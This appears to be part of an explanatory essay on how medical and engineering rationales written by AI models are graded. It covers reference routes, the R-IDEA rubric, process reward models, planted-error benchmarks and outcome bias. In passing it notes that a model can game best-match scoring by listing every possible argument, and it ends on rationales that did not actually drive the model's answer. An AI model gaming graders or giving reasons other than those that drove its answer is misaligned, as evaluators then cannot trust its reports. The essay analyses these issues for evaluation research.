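Zhou and colleagues had human experts mark the same rationales to check their grader, GPT-4o-mini. The correlation between the two sets of marks was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on which model had written the rationales. The experts and the grader also ranked the models very similarly overall. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.88, so they disagreed about the order of roughly 4 of the 66 pairs of models. The grader took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, while the experts took almost 62 hours.

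Agreement with the experts depended mostly on the reference. When GPT-4o-mini had to identify the steps a question needed without a reference, its scores had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.27 with the experts' scores. It scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, higher than the experts scored any of them. Text-similarity measures did little better, with correlations from −0.17 to 0.45. Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Larger models scored Llama-3.3-70B's rationales at about 0.52 to 0.55, while three small ones scored the same rationales at 0.70 to 0.89.

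GPT-4o-mini's agreement with experts is less impressive on individual steps than on rankings. On average, experts accepted 85% of the steps it credited, and it credited 84% of the steps they accepted, for an F1 score of 0.843, where 1 is perfect. But if experts accept 60% of all steps, a grader that credited every step would have an F1 of 0.75. In one error, GPT-4o-mini credited a line of reasoning that the model being graded had tried and then abandoned.

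The correlations are also hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' task in two ways. The experts either decided for themselves which steps a question needed and counted how many were present, or checked whether each step of the reference was present. If they made their own lists, the high correlations suggest that the references contain what other doctors would look for. If they worked from the references, the correlations show only that GPT-4o-mini can apply a checklist much as a doctor would, which it could do even if the checklist were wrong.

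### The penalty for a different route

Zhou and colleagues recommend grader models that follow instructions well, for example by rejecting rationales that "deviate from or contradict the reference standard". Contradicting a good reference is usually a fault, but a grader that followed this instruction perfectly would also mark down sound rationales whose reasoning merely differs from the reference.

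The Wells rationale and the judgement rationale for the hip patient show how large the penalty can be. Written out in steps, they have only the beginning and the end in common:

| Step | Wells route | Judgement route |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has signs of a clot in the leg, a fast pulse and recent surgery | Yes | Yes |
| These findings are worth 3, 1.5 and 1.5 points | Yes | |
| The total is 6 | Yes | |
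| A total above 4 makes an embolism likely | Yes | |
| The overall clinical picture makes the probability high | | Yes |
| At that probability, a normal D-dimer could not exclude an embolism | | Yes |
| The patient should have the scan without a D-dimer test first | Yes | Yes |

A complete judgement rationale contains two of the five steps in a Wells reference, so it scores 2/5 against that reference but 4/4 against a judgement reference. A complete Wells rationale scores 2/4 against the judgement reference. Each rationale's score therefore depends on which doctor wrote the reference. A Wells rationale that stopped after adding up the points, without mentioning the threshold or recommending the scan, would score 3/5 against the Wells reference, higher than the complete judgement rationale.

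This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models always give complete, sound rationales, but one takes the judgement route on 20% of questions like this and the other on 70%. The first model averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 against Wells references, and the second averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. The two models reason equally well, but the gap of 0.30 between their scores is about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the twelve models in the experts' marks on MedThink-Bench. The effect on a real benchmark should be smaller, because many questions have one obvious route and alternative routes often share more than two steps.

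Some benchmarks accept several answers but only one route to them. In *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a model has to choose among five software tools to interpret scans, pathology slides and reports. *MedCTA* lists several acceptable answers when more than one is correct, but each of its 107 tasks has a single reference route. Reviewers trimmed these routes to remove unnecessary steps, such as drawing a box around a vein before looking for a clot in it. A model that drew the box could therefore reach the right diagnosis and still depart from the reference. None of the 18 models succeeded on any task under the strictest scoring of routes. Having only one reference route makes this result harder to interpret, though it is probably not the main reason for it, because the models often stopped too early or used the wrong tool.

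### Accepting the best match

If the panel keeps a set of accepted routes, the grader can score the rationale against each of them and keep the highest score. The complete Wells and judgement rationales would then both score 1. (Graders who match engineering solutions against expected milestones have the same choice.)

Grading 500 questions against three reference routes each, instead of one, would raise the cost from 80 cents to about $2.40. The main expense would be the experts' time, since they would have to write and review 1,500 lists of steps instead of 500.

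Best-match scoring also raises the scores of weak rationales. Suppose a vague rationale has a 50% chance of containing any given step. Scored against one four-step reference, it averages 0.50 and gets full marks 6% of the time. Scored against the closest of three four-step references with no steps in common, it averages 0.71 and gets full marks 18% of the time. Complete rationales gain nothing, so the gap between their scores and those of weak rationales narrows.

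The least demanding route can set the standard for every rationale. If the panel accepts "the calf is swollen after surgery, so scan" as a complete two-step route, almost any rationale for the hip patient will get full marks. The panel therefore has to require the same level of detail in every route.

A model can also exploit the rule by giving every argument it can produce. A response that gave all three of the propranolol panel's diagnoses as true would match all three doctors' references in full, although none of the doctors would agree with it. To prevent this, the grader could deduct marks for claims that conflict with the matched route, or the question writer could ask the model to commit to one explanation.

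These methods don't help when a response uses valid reasoning that nobody on the panel wrote down. To find such cases, a doctor should read a sample of the responses with a correct answer and a low rationale score before anyone concludes that their reasoning was bad.

### A general rubric: R-IDEA

A general rubric avoids the route penalty because it describes what any good rationale contains, not the steps for one case. The best-known example in recent tests of language models is R-IDEA, short for Revised-IDEA, a ten-point scale for how well doctors document their clinical reasoning. Its four parts are:

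- an interpretive summary of the case
- a differential diagnosis, with the most likely conditions first
- an explanation of the reasons for the leading diagnosis
- the alternative diagnoses, with reasons for thinking them less likely

A good note on the hip patient would summarise the findings, rank embolism first, explain why, and say why an alternative such as pneumonia is less likely. The explanation could use the Wells score or clinical judgement. But with no list of correct steps to grade against, only a grader who knows the medicine and checks the case will notice an invented test or a false claim.

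In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) used R-IDEA to test OpenAI's o1-preview on 20 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients. According to the preprint, each case had four stages: the first presentation, further questions about symptoms, the physical examination and the test results. At each stage the model summarised the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses and justified the ranking. Two attending physicians scored the 80 responses, and a third settled disagreements.

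| Author of the response | Responses with full marks |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 (98%) |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Residents | 16 of 72 (22%) |

The two graders gave the same mark to 79 of the 80 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. Both must have given full marks to at least 77 responses, so the high kappa depends on at most three responses and is weak evidence of reliability. In another part of the same study, nearly all the marks also had the same value, and two physicians had a kappa of only 0.26 despite agreeing on 113 of 130 plans for further tests (87%).

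The kappa also doesn't measure whether these graders were as strict as the graders in the earlier study, which supplied the marks for GPT-4 and the doctors.

### The ceiling, and the reward for thorough writing

A scale on which a model gets full marks 98% of the time cannot show whether a later model is better. R-IDEA scores were already close to this point before o1-preview. In an earlier study by Stephanie Cabral and colleagues, GPT-4 had a median score of 10 out of 10, attending physicians 9 and residents 8 (Physician's Weekly, 2024). The medians for GPT-4 and the attending physicians differ by one point, but GPT-4 got a perfect score 59% of the time and the attending physicians 35%.

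In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal, who works on AI at Imperial College London, thinks models have saturated the benchmarks in Brodeur and colleagues' study. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey says such results "can measure reasoning quality, but not system safety".

R-IDEA measures the quality of the written account, so even the first half of Carneiro's remark gives it too much credit. An attending physician may consider pneumonia, reject it within a second and not write it down. The physician then loses marks even if the thinking was faultless, whereas a model loses nothing by spelling out every alternative.

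One result from the same cases supports this objection. Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each response included at the first stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. So the model was far ahead in documentation but had no clear lead in thinking of the diagnoses that matter most. This comparison used only 18 cases, though, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

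allenlimd's critique gives an extreme example of the reward for length, from a different scale in the study. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark.

R-IDEA rewards thorough notes, which are useful because a patient may be safer if the next doctor on the ward can read why a colleague ruled out pneumonia. A hospital that wants a model to draft notes therefore has good reason to care about its R-IDEA score. Finding out whether doctors or models reason better would require a fairer comparison, in which both are given the same word limit and marking scheme, and the same graders mark all the responses without knowing who wrote them. The hospital would also need to check separately that a well-documented differential diagnosis is a good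 one.

### Marking each step

In step-by-step marking, a grader reads each step of the model's own rationale and decides whether it is correct, given the question and the steps before it. This takes human experts a long time, so developers train process reward models to do it. These language models give each step a probability of being correct. (An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole response.) Developers use the step scores to train other models or to choose among several answers.

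A common way to combine the step scores is to take the lowest, on the principle that an argument is only as good as its weakest step. If four steps score 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.92, the rationale gets 0.30. Their average, 0.79, would hide the bad step.

A process reward model needs many labelled steps to learn from. Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of mathematical solutions, and found that the resulting process reward models beat outcome reward models (described in Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MedPRMBench*). Because human labels are expensive, others have automated the labelling. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step several times, and scores the step higher the more often the model reaches the right answer.

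Zheng and colleagues repeat a known criticism of such methods, that they undervalue sound early steps that don't lead to the right answer. The opposite error, overvaluing unsound steps, matters more when the answer is easy to reach. Suppose a model continues eight times from the step "The patient's D-dimer was high", which refers to a test the model invented. All eight continuations will probably recommend the scan, so the step gets a perfect score. Labeling steps this way applies outcome-only scoring to each one.

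### How MedPRMBench made and labelled its errors

Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba tested how well graders detect bad steps in medical rationales by planting errors in them. They took questions from seven medical datasets, one of which came with reasoning by experts. Language models wrote the reasoning for the other six, and the researchers kept only the rationales that reached the right answer.

Language models then rewrote each rationale to include errors from a list of 14 types. A program compared the two versions to find the changed steps and proposed error labels for them. Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals checked the original reasoning and the proposed labels, and in nearly every case a second physician checked the first one's work. The finished test has 113,910 labelled steps across 6,500 questions, each of which has one correct and one altered rationale.

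One altered rationale resembles the invented-test rationale. It includes a made-up result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, relies on that result in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma.

The physicians also found errors in the original reasoning, objecting to 17.7% of the experts' rationales and 5.3% of the language models'. This doesn't show that the models reason better, because the researchers had already discarded model rationales with wrong answers, and the two sets of rationales covered different cases. But the experts' rate is a reason for caution about using a single expert's rationale as a reference.

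### How well graders detect bad steps

A grader can miss errors or reject correct steps, so both need to be measured. QwQ-32B detected 85.7% of the errors but accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the altered rationales, because it rejected nearly every step. GPT-5.4, the best of the general-purpose models, detected 79.0% and accepted 74.3%. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar questions. It detected 75.7% of errors, accepted 95.2% of correct steps, and wrongly found errors in only 2.0% of the fully correct rationales.

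The trained model was much better at some kinds of error than others:

| Planted error | Example for the hip patient | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The Wells points add up to 9 | 97.5% |
| Dismissal of reasonable alternatives | The Wells score is the only valid way to estimate the probability | 96.8% |
| False medical claim | Recent surgery makes a clot less likely | 67.2% |
| Missing safety check | Give anticoagulants, with no mention of bleeding risk after surgery | 68.8% |
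| Missing prerequisite | Order a scan with contrast dye, with no mention of kidney function | 53.4% |

Omissions are hard to catch with this method because a missing step has no text to mark. The grader has to notice the gap and object to a later step that depends on it. Comparison with a reference detects missing steps easily but misses false claims that the expert's list doesn't cover. Using both methods would catch more errors than using either alone, but would require both writing references and labelling steps.

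A more troubling result came when Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the rationale unchanged. A grader that checked the rationale against the patient's case should have rejected many steps it had previously accepted, but the trained model gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. The figure was 96.6% even for steps that physicians had marked as wrong for the particular patient, such as using an adult dose for a child.

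The model therefore seems to judge mostly from the rationale itself. That can work when the rationale repeats the facts of the case and then contradicts them, or when planted errors have a recognisable style. It would not work for the invented-test rationale, because that error shows only when the rationale is compared with the case notes. Real errors may also be harder to recognise by style than planted ones, so a grader that scores high on MedPRMBench may still miss them.

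The scores were also poor at choosing between whole responses. Zheng and colleagues had three models write 64 answers to each question in two datasets. Picking the answer with the highest-scoring rationale did worse than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by the rationale scores did better than the simple vote in all six, but by at most 1.1 percentage points.

### What a step label means when experts disagree

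To measure agreement, Zheng and colleagues had two physicians independently check the same 1,000 altered rationales, which contained 5,763 steps. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of the step labels, with a kappa of 0.69, and disagreed on about 880, or nearly one per rationale. These figures may overstate how much they would agree unaided, because both started from the same proposed labels and could accept them unchanged.

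Some of these disagreements must be slips and others differences of opinion, but binary labels don't distinguish the two, and the data include no repeat judgements that could.

The Wells rationale could get an error label for a missing prerequisite. Zheng and colleagues' example of this error is a recommendation for a scan with contrast dye that doesn't mention kidney function. CT pulmonary angiography uses contrast dye, and the Wells rationale doesn't mention the kidneys. Some doctors would insist on checking kidney function first, while others would scan a breathless patient before the result came back, so the label would depend on which kind of doctor marked the rationale.

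Suppose 60% of doctors accept the judgement rationale's claim that a normal D-dimer could not exclude an embolism. Two doctors chosen at random would give the claim the same label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A process reward model trained on many labels for steps like this would learn to score them at about 0.60. It might give the same score to a step that every expert would accept but for which the model's prediction is uncertain. A user could not tell from the score whether experts disagree or the prediction is uncertain.

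If the lowest-scoring step sets the score, the judgement rationale can't get more than 0.60, while a Wells rationale with no disputed steps could get 0.95. This rule therefore brings back the route penalty, even though nobody wrote a reference rationale.

MedPRMBench partly accounts for multiple valid routes to an answer. One of its 14 error types is dismissing reasonable alternatives, and under that type's definition, graders should give high scores to correct steps on any well-supported path, such as surgery or focused radiotherapy for an early cancer. But the benchmark includes only one correct rationale per question, so it can test whether a grader marks down a dismissive sentence but not whether the grader would accept a second valid route to the same answer.

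The researchers also dropped 1,600 of 14,981 cases (about 11%) because of disputed corrections. When a physician corrected the original reasoning or the error labels, three language models voted on whether the correction was justified, and the researchers dropped the case if fewer than two agreed with the physician. For corrections to the reasoning, the researchers told the models to reject objections that were too strict or a matter of preference.

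Dropping a case is more cautious than letting the models overrule the physician, and it probably removed many careless corrections. It also removed the cases where physicians and models disagreed most clearly, so the remaining labels may make the models seem to agree with physicians more than they do. GPT-5.4 was one of the voters and then ranked first among the general-purpose graders. That may be a coincidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also voted and did much worse.

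A better labelling scheme would record how many experts accepted each step, or at least have a third category for steps that competent doctors dispute. The lowest-step rule could then apply only to steps that experts agree are wrong. The judgement rationale would keep its high score, with a note that doctors disagree about the D-dimer. Zheng and colleagues published the physicians' original labels and the models' votes along with the final labels, so other researchers can apply a different rule to the same judgements.

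## How knowing the answer affects graders

Many of the graders described so far knew the right answer when they scored a model's reasons. Jin and colleagues, for example, gave their nine physicians the official answer and explanation for each of GPT-4V's cases. A physician who knows that a diagnosis is right may read the argument for it generously, and one who knows it is wrong may look harder for mistakes. Judging reasoning by how the answer turned out is called outcome bias. If the bias is strong, the rationale score partly repeats what the answer score already measures.

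### One decision with two endings

In the classic experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

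Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, the decision with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher. The students already knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the death gave them no new information about the quality of the decision.

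Each student saw both versions, and many said they had repeated a rating they remembered, which probably shrank the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each read only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

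Telling graders to ignore the outcome may not help much. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should affect the ratings, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher. In the replication, most people thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it shouldn't still rated successes 0.75 points higher.

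In another experiment, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They knew that a fair roulette wheel had decided the result. Baron and Hershey suspected that people pay more attention to arguments that fit the outcome, so that after a death the 8% risk seems more important. They found some evidence of this when participants rated the arguments separately, but not for every kind of decision, so it can't be the whole explanation.

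### When the answer is fair evidence

Using an outcome to judge a decision is sometimes reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, the outcome can reveal something about what the decision maker knew. If all we know about a space shuttle launch is that it ended in disaster, we have some reason to suspect a bad decision. Once we have all the information the decision maker had, the outcome gives us no further evidence about that decision.

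A grader usually has the model's full prompt and rationale but may lack the expertise or time to check them. A hospital manager who can't tell whether a model has applied the Wells score correctly should trust the rationale more after learning that the answer was right. In the earlier example, a right answer raised the probability that the rationale was sound from 70% to about 85%. A specialist who has checked every step learns much less from the answer.

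How a grader should treat a wrong answer also depends on whether sound reasoning can lead to one. A wrong result in a calculation proves that there is a mistake somewhere, so the grader should look for it. But a diagnosis can be well reasoned and still wrong. A doctor might have excellent reasons to think that the hip patient has an embolism, and the scan might still show clear arteries and a patch of pneumonia. Marking down the doctor's reasoning because of the scan would be outcome bias.

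Even when graders can fairly give a rationale extra marks for reaching the right answer, anyone who later adds the rationale score to the answer score counts the answer twice. A hospital combining the scores would do better to have graders mark only the text of the rationale, and then decide for itself how much weight to give the answer.

### Engineering problems with a computed solution

Engineering is a good field for studying the link between answers and reasons, because a program can calculate every step of a solution. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses 150 templates from five branches of engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic numbers, writes a question and works out the full solution. The researchers have since revised the benchmark to include models from 2026.

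In one template, two identical pumps cool the same loop, and the loop fails only when both pumps have failed. The problem is to find how long the loop lasts on average, assuming that a pump's age doesn't affect its chance of failing. If each pump lasts 2,000 hours on average, the first failure comes after an average of 2,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 hours with both running. The remaining pump lasts another 2,000 hours on average, so the answer is 3,000 hours.

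To check their automated scoring, Gull and colleagues had 15 engineers label 300 responses from five language models, with three engineers reading each response. The engineers marked every step, the final answer and the overall soundness of the reasoning. The correctness of the final answer predicted the soundness verdict almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.974 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If every answer were either right or wrong, the AUROC would be the average of the share of sound responses that had right answers and the share of unsound responses that had wrong answers.

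Much of this link is probably real, because it is hard to arrive at exactly 3,000 hours by bad reasoning. The engineers also kept reading critically when the answer was right, since they marked 178 steps as wrong in solutions with correct answers. All but three were calculation slips, most of which did little damage to the rest of the solution.

But there are also signs that the answer influenced the verdicts. Responses with right answers nearly always counted as sound, so the slips in them must rarely have changed the verdict. When engineers read 137 wrong answers from four other models, calculation slips were again the most common fault. Graders therefore seem to forgive a slip if the final answer is still right, but not if it's wrong. That makes sense for judging whether a bridge will stand up, but less sense for judging reasoning, because the model may have made the same kind of mistake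 in both cases. The comparison is only suggestive, as the slips behind wrong answers may have been larger.

Only three of the 178 wrong steps were conceptual errors. Models may rarely reach the right number from a wrong principle, or the engineers may have missed some conceptual errors because the matching result reassured them. They caught all of the planted errors when checking the templates, but those were wrong constants, signs, unit conversions and printed results, which a careful person can find by redoing the calculation, so that check doesn't show how well they spot conceptual errors.

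The engineers labelled each response's steps, answer and soundness together, so the 0.974 may reflect bias as well as the real link between them. Applying the figure to medicine would be a mistake because the link is weaker there.

### Misstated rules behind correct answers

The engineers had found few conceptual errors behind correct answers, so Gull and colleagues planted some in 60 clean responses. In each, they misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any numbers. In the pump problem, such an error might be "the second pump lasts another 2,000 hours because it was idle until the first one failed". Both pumps were running all along, so the reason is false, but the 2,000 and the 3,000 are still correct.

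Four language models then graded each altered step and, separately, its original version. An error counted as caught only if the grader objected to the altered version and not to the original. The best grader caught about a third of the errors. Counting the vaguer label "other", which covers irrelevant or nonsensical steps, raised the highest total to 33 of 60. The automatic checks on numbers caught none, as expected.

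This doesn't establish that the graders showed outcome bias. They had the correct solution to compare with, and every number in the altered step matched it. They were also told to accept correct steps that took a different path from the reference. That rule helps avoid the route penalty, but it may have encouraged them to let a strange sentence pass. Testing whether the right answer made them lenient would require planting the same misstated rules in responses with wrong answers and comparing the results.

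Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, come closer to that comparison. They asked each of ten models to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed rationale, then asked the same model whether its response fitted that description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.58 on this test and 0.79 on a similar one in which both the answer and the reasons were wrong. If chance is 50%, as for a yes-or-no question, the models contradicted themselves about 21% of the time when the answer was right and 10% when it was wrong.

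Outcome bias could explain the direction of the gap, but it may also be harder to write a bad argument for a true conclusion than for a false one. If a model tries to write a flawed rationale, accidentally writes a good one and later calls it good, the test records a contradiction even though the model graded correctly. An outside expert would need to check which rationales were flawed. The scores also varied widely, from −0.05 for GPT-5 to 1.00 for the older GPT-4o, and each model had few trials.

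### Planted errors in medical responses

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on medical rubrics. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three benchmarks, including HealthBench, and had another model insert one error into each response. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, a made-up study and a missed reason not to give a drug. One error changed a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. A grader then scored both versions of each response with the benchmark's own rubric.

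Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues summarise each benchmark by adding the share of pairs in which the original scored higher to half the share of ties, so a useless rubric would get 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics did best, at 0.599, which means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, was close to chance.

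Twelve clinical reviewers read a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair, and in 80.3% of their verdicts they said the planted error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could do so, and the rubrics were especially bad at detecting these. Nobody had verified that o3's original answers were free of errors, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. This matters less for comparing the two versions of each answer, since they differed only in the planted error.

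These misses have little to do with outcome bias. The grader judged each criterion separately, and a response meets a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" whether it suggests the right dose or a hundred times as much. The grader would have caught the error only if the rubric's author had anticipated it. A grader using the three-criterion rubric for the hip patient, for example, would miss a wrong dose of anticoagulant.

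Adding rubric criteria for the planted types of error helped graders detect some of those types. Graders then detected 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but they also often called real studies fabricated, particularly ones published after their training data ended. Searching for outside evidence on each claim in a response flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original responses, and it isn't clear how many of those flags were false alarms.

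### When the rationale changes the verdict on the answer

Reasons can also affect how graders judge an answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), language models judged whether answers to factual questions were right, without an answer key. They saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. On one set of questions, all the answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and only 23.2% were right.

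| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning hidden | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning shown | Right answers rejected, reasoning hidden | Right answers rejected, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The percentages are recalculated from the published shares of all answers. Seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept almost every answer. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better at spotting wrong answers, but Claude also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Claude may have done so because the small model that wrote the answers had reached many of the right ones by poor reasoning. Even the strong graders were more likely to accept wrong answers when a better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning.

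Style can mislead graders in a similar way. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had seven small models choose the better of two responses. Rewriting the worse response to appeal to a known weakness, such as a preference for novel information, raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. These models were poor graders even before the rewriting, with error rates between 37% and 49%, compared with 50% for guessing, so stronger models may be less easily misled.

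When a grader gives one overall mark for a response, the answer could therefore raise their opinion of the rationale, the rationale could raise their opinion of the answer, or both. Having different graders mark the two parts is safer.

### Why clinicians agree in one study and not in another

Researchers often defend their rationale scores by reporting that the graders agreed, though the figures vary widely. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three senior orthopaedic surgeons rated the models' rationales for patients with low back pain. They scored five qualities, such as relevance and freedom from harm, on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the rationales rather than between the raters, ranged from 0.758 to 0.952.

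In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians agreed far less when they rated 150 discharge notes that language models had written for patients at a Swiss hospital. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.326, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two physicians compared the same pair of models, they preferred the same one 62% to 74% of the time (chance is 50%).

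Burn and colleagues also report a Kendall's W of 0.009 for how similarly the physicians ranked the models, which is hard to believe. W would average 1 ÷ 9, or about 0.11, if nine people ranked the models at random, so 0.009 would mean that the physicians agreed less than that. This is inconsistent with the preference figures, so the alpha is a better guide to how much the physicians agreed.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. A discharge note is long, and physicians may reasonably want different things from it. The notes were also similar in quality, and raters find it harder to agree on small differences. Median scores for the five model set-ups were between 28 and 33 out of 45. The statistics aren't equivalent either. If Ma and colleagues' correlations describe the average of three surgeons' ratings, the lowest one, 0.758, corresponds to about 0.51 for a single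 surgeon.

The graders' preparation may also have mattered. Burn and colleagues gave their physicians written instructions. Ma and colleagues' surgeons first studied the checklist together with the standard recommendations and rationales. This is a good way to get consistent marks, but the surgeons may have agreed partly because they had all learned the same preferred argument.

Knowing the answer can raise agreement between graders without making them more accurate, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that grading has improved. Suppose that half of a set of rationales are sound, and two graders working independently each judge soundness correctly 70% of the time. They will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the rationales. If they instead pass every rationale with a right answer and fail the rest, without reading any of them, they will agree on 100%. But if 70% of the right answers have sound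 rationales and 70% of the wrong answers have unsound ones, their verdicts are still only 70% accurate.

In the back-pain study, knowing that a diagnosis was wrong probably didn't lower the surgeons' scores for its rationale much. About a quarter of DeepSeek's diagnoses were wrong, yet its rationales averaged 4.88 out of 5 for groundedness, which measures whether the patient's details support what the model wrote. Even if every lost mark came from a case with a wrong diagnosis, those cases would have lost only about half a point on average. The surgeons seem to have rated rationales as well grounded even when they led to the wrong disease.

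Another reason not to treat agreement as proof of quality is that a grader can apply the same wrong idea every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their consistency scores for models with how often the models repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The most consistent models were also the most prone to those mistakes.

### A two-by-two design

None of these studies can show how much of a rationale's score comes from its answer. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original had a group who rated the decision without learning the outcome. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether a success raises the rating, a failure lowers it, or both.

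An evaluator can fill this gap by collecting responses that cover all four combinations of right or wrong answers and sound or unsound rationales. The evaluator then tells some graders, but not others, whether each answer was right, and asks all of them to score only the rationale.

Wrong answers with sound rationales are very rare in engineering calculations, but they can occur in medicine if the label is a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose the model is asked what is causing the hip patient's breathlessness and answers "pulmonary embolism". A sound rationale would cite the swollen calf, the pulse and the recent surgery, while an unsound one would cite a D-dimer test that nobody did. With either rationale, the answer is right if the scan finds a clot and wrong if it finds only pneumonia.

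The estimate of outcome bias is a difference between two differences:

bias = (score for right answers, shown − score for wrong answers, shown) − (score for right answers, hidden − score for wrong answers, hidden)

"Shown" and "hidden" refer to whether the graders know if the answer was right. The second bracket is needed because rationales for right answers may actually be a little better, even among those that count as sound. Graders who don't know the outcome can detect that difference only from the text, so subtracting the difference they find leaves the effect of knowing the outcome.

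Suppose graders give these average scores out of 10:

| Rationale | Answer | Outcome shown | Outcome hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Sound | Wrong | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Unsound | Right | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 2.8 | 3.6 |

For sound rationales, the bias is (8.8 − 6.4) − (8.2 − 7.8) = 2.0 points. For unsound ones it is (5.6 − 2.8) − (4.2 − 3.6) = 2.2, so the average is 2.1. Most of the bias comes from cases where the rationale is unsound but the answer is right, or the reverse. Showing graders the correct answer adds 1.4 points to an unsound rationale with a right answer and takes 1.4 points from a sound rationale with a wrong one.

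The same table shows that these graders distinguish sound rationales from unsound ones better when they don't know the outcome. Sound rationales score an average of 4.1 points more than unsound ones when the outcome is hidden, and 3.4 points more when it is shown. Knowing the outcome might help less expert graders on an ordinary set of responses, where right answers usually go with sound reasons. The evaluator should therefore tell all the graders that the design breaks this link. Otherwise, some of the apparent bias could come from graders sensibly guessing that a right answer has sound reasons behind it.

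With 100 independent scores in each of the eight conditions, and a standard deviation of 2 points within each, the standard error of the average bias would be about 0.28. A bias of 2.1 would be easy to detect, and even one of 0.6 would probably be detectable. Human graders should see each case in only one condition, because Baron and Hershey's students remembered their earlier ratings, but a model grader can start each time with no memory of earlier ratings.

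The hardest part of measuring this bias is hiding the outcome from graders. Removing the last line of a response doesn't hide it, because the rationale usually reveals the answer, and a specialist may know whether that answer is right. Graders in the hidden condition would then also be biased, and the estimate of the bias would be too low. Cases that only a later test resolved are better because specialists are less likely to know the right answer.

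An even cleaner version uses the same rationale twice and changes only the reported scan result, as Baron and Hershey did with the bypass operation. This also works for contested rationales, because nobody has to decide first whether they are sound. For example, emergency doctors could read the judgement rationale, which holds that a normal D-dimer could not exclude an embolism in the hip patient. Half would learn that the scan found a clot, and half that it didn't. Neither result bears on the claim, because the patient never had the blood test. If 70% of the first group accepted the rationale and only 50% of the second, the scan result would account for 20 percentage points of the apparent expert agreement.

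## Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

Graders mark more fairly when they don't know the scan result, but even a perfectly fair grader can't tell from a rationale whether it influenced the model's answer. The hinted rationale for the hip patient got full marks on the rubric because its medical content was correct, although the model had chosen the scan because of a colleague's remark.

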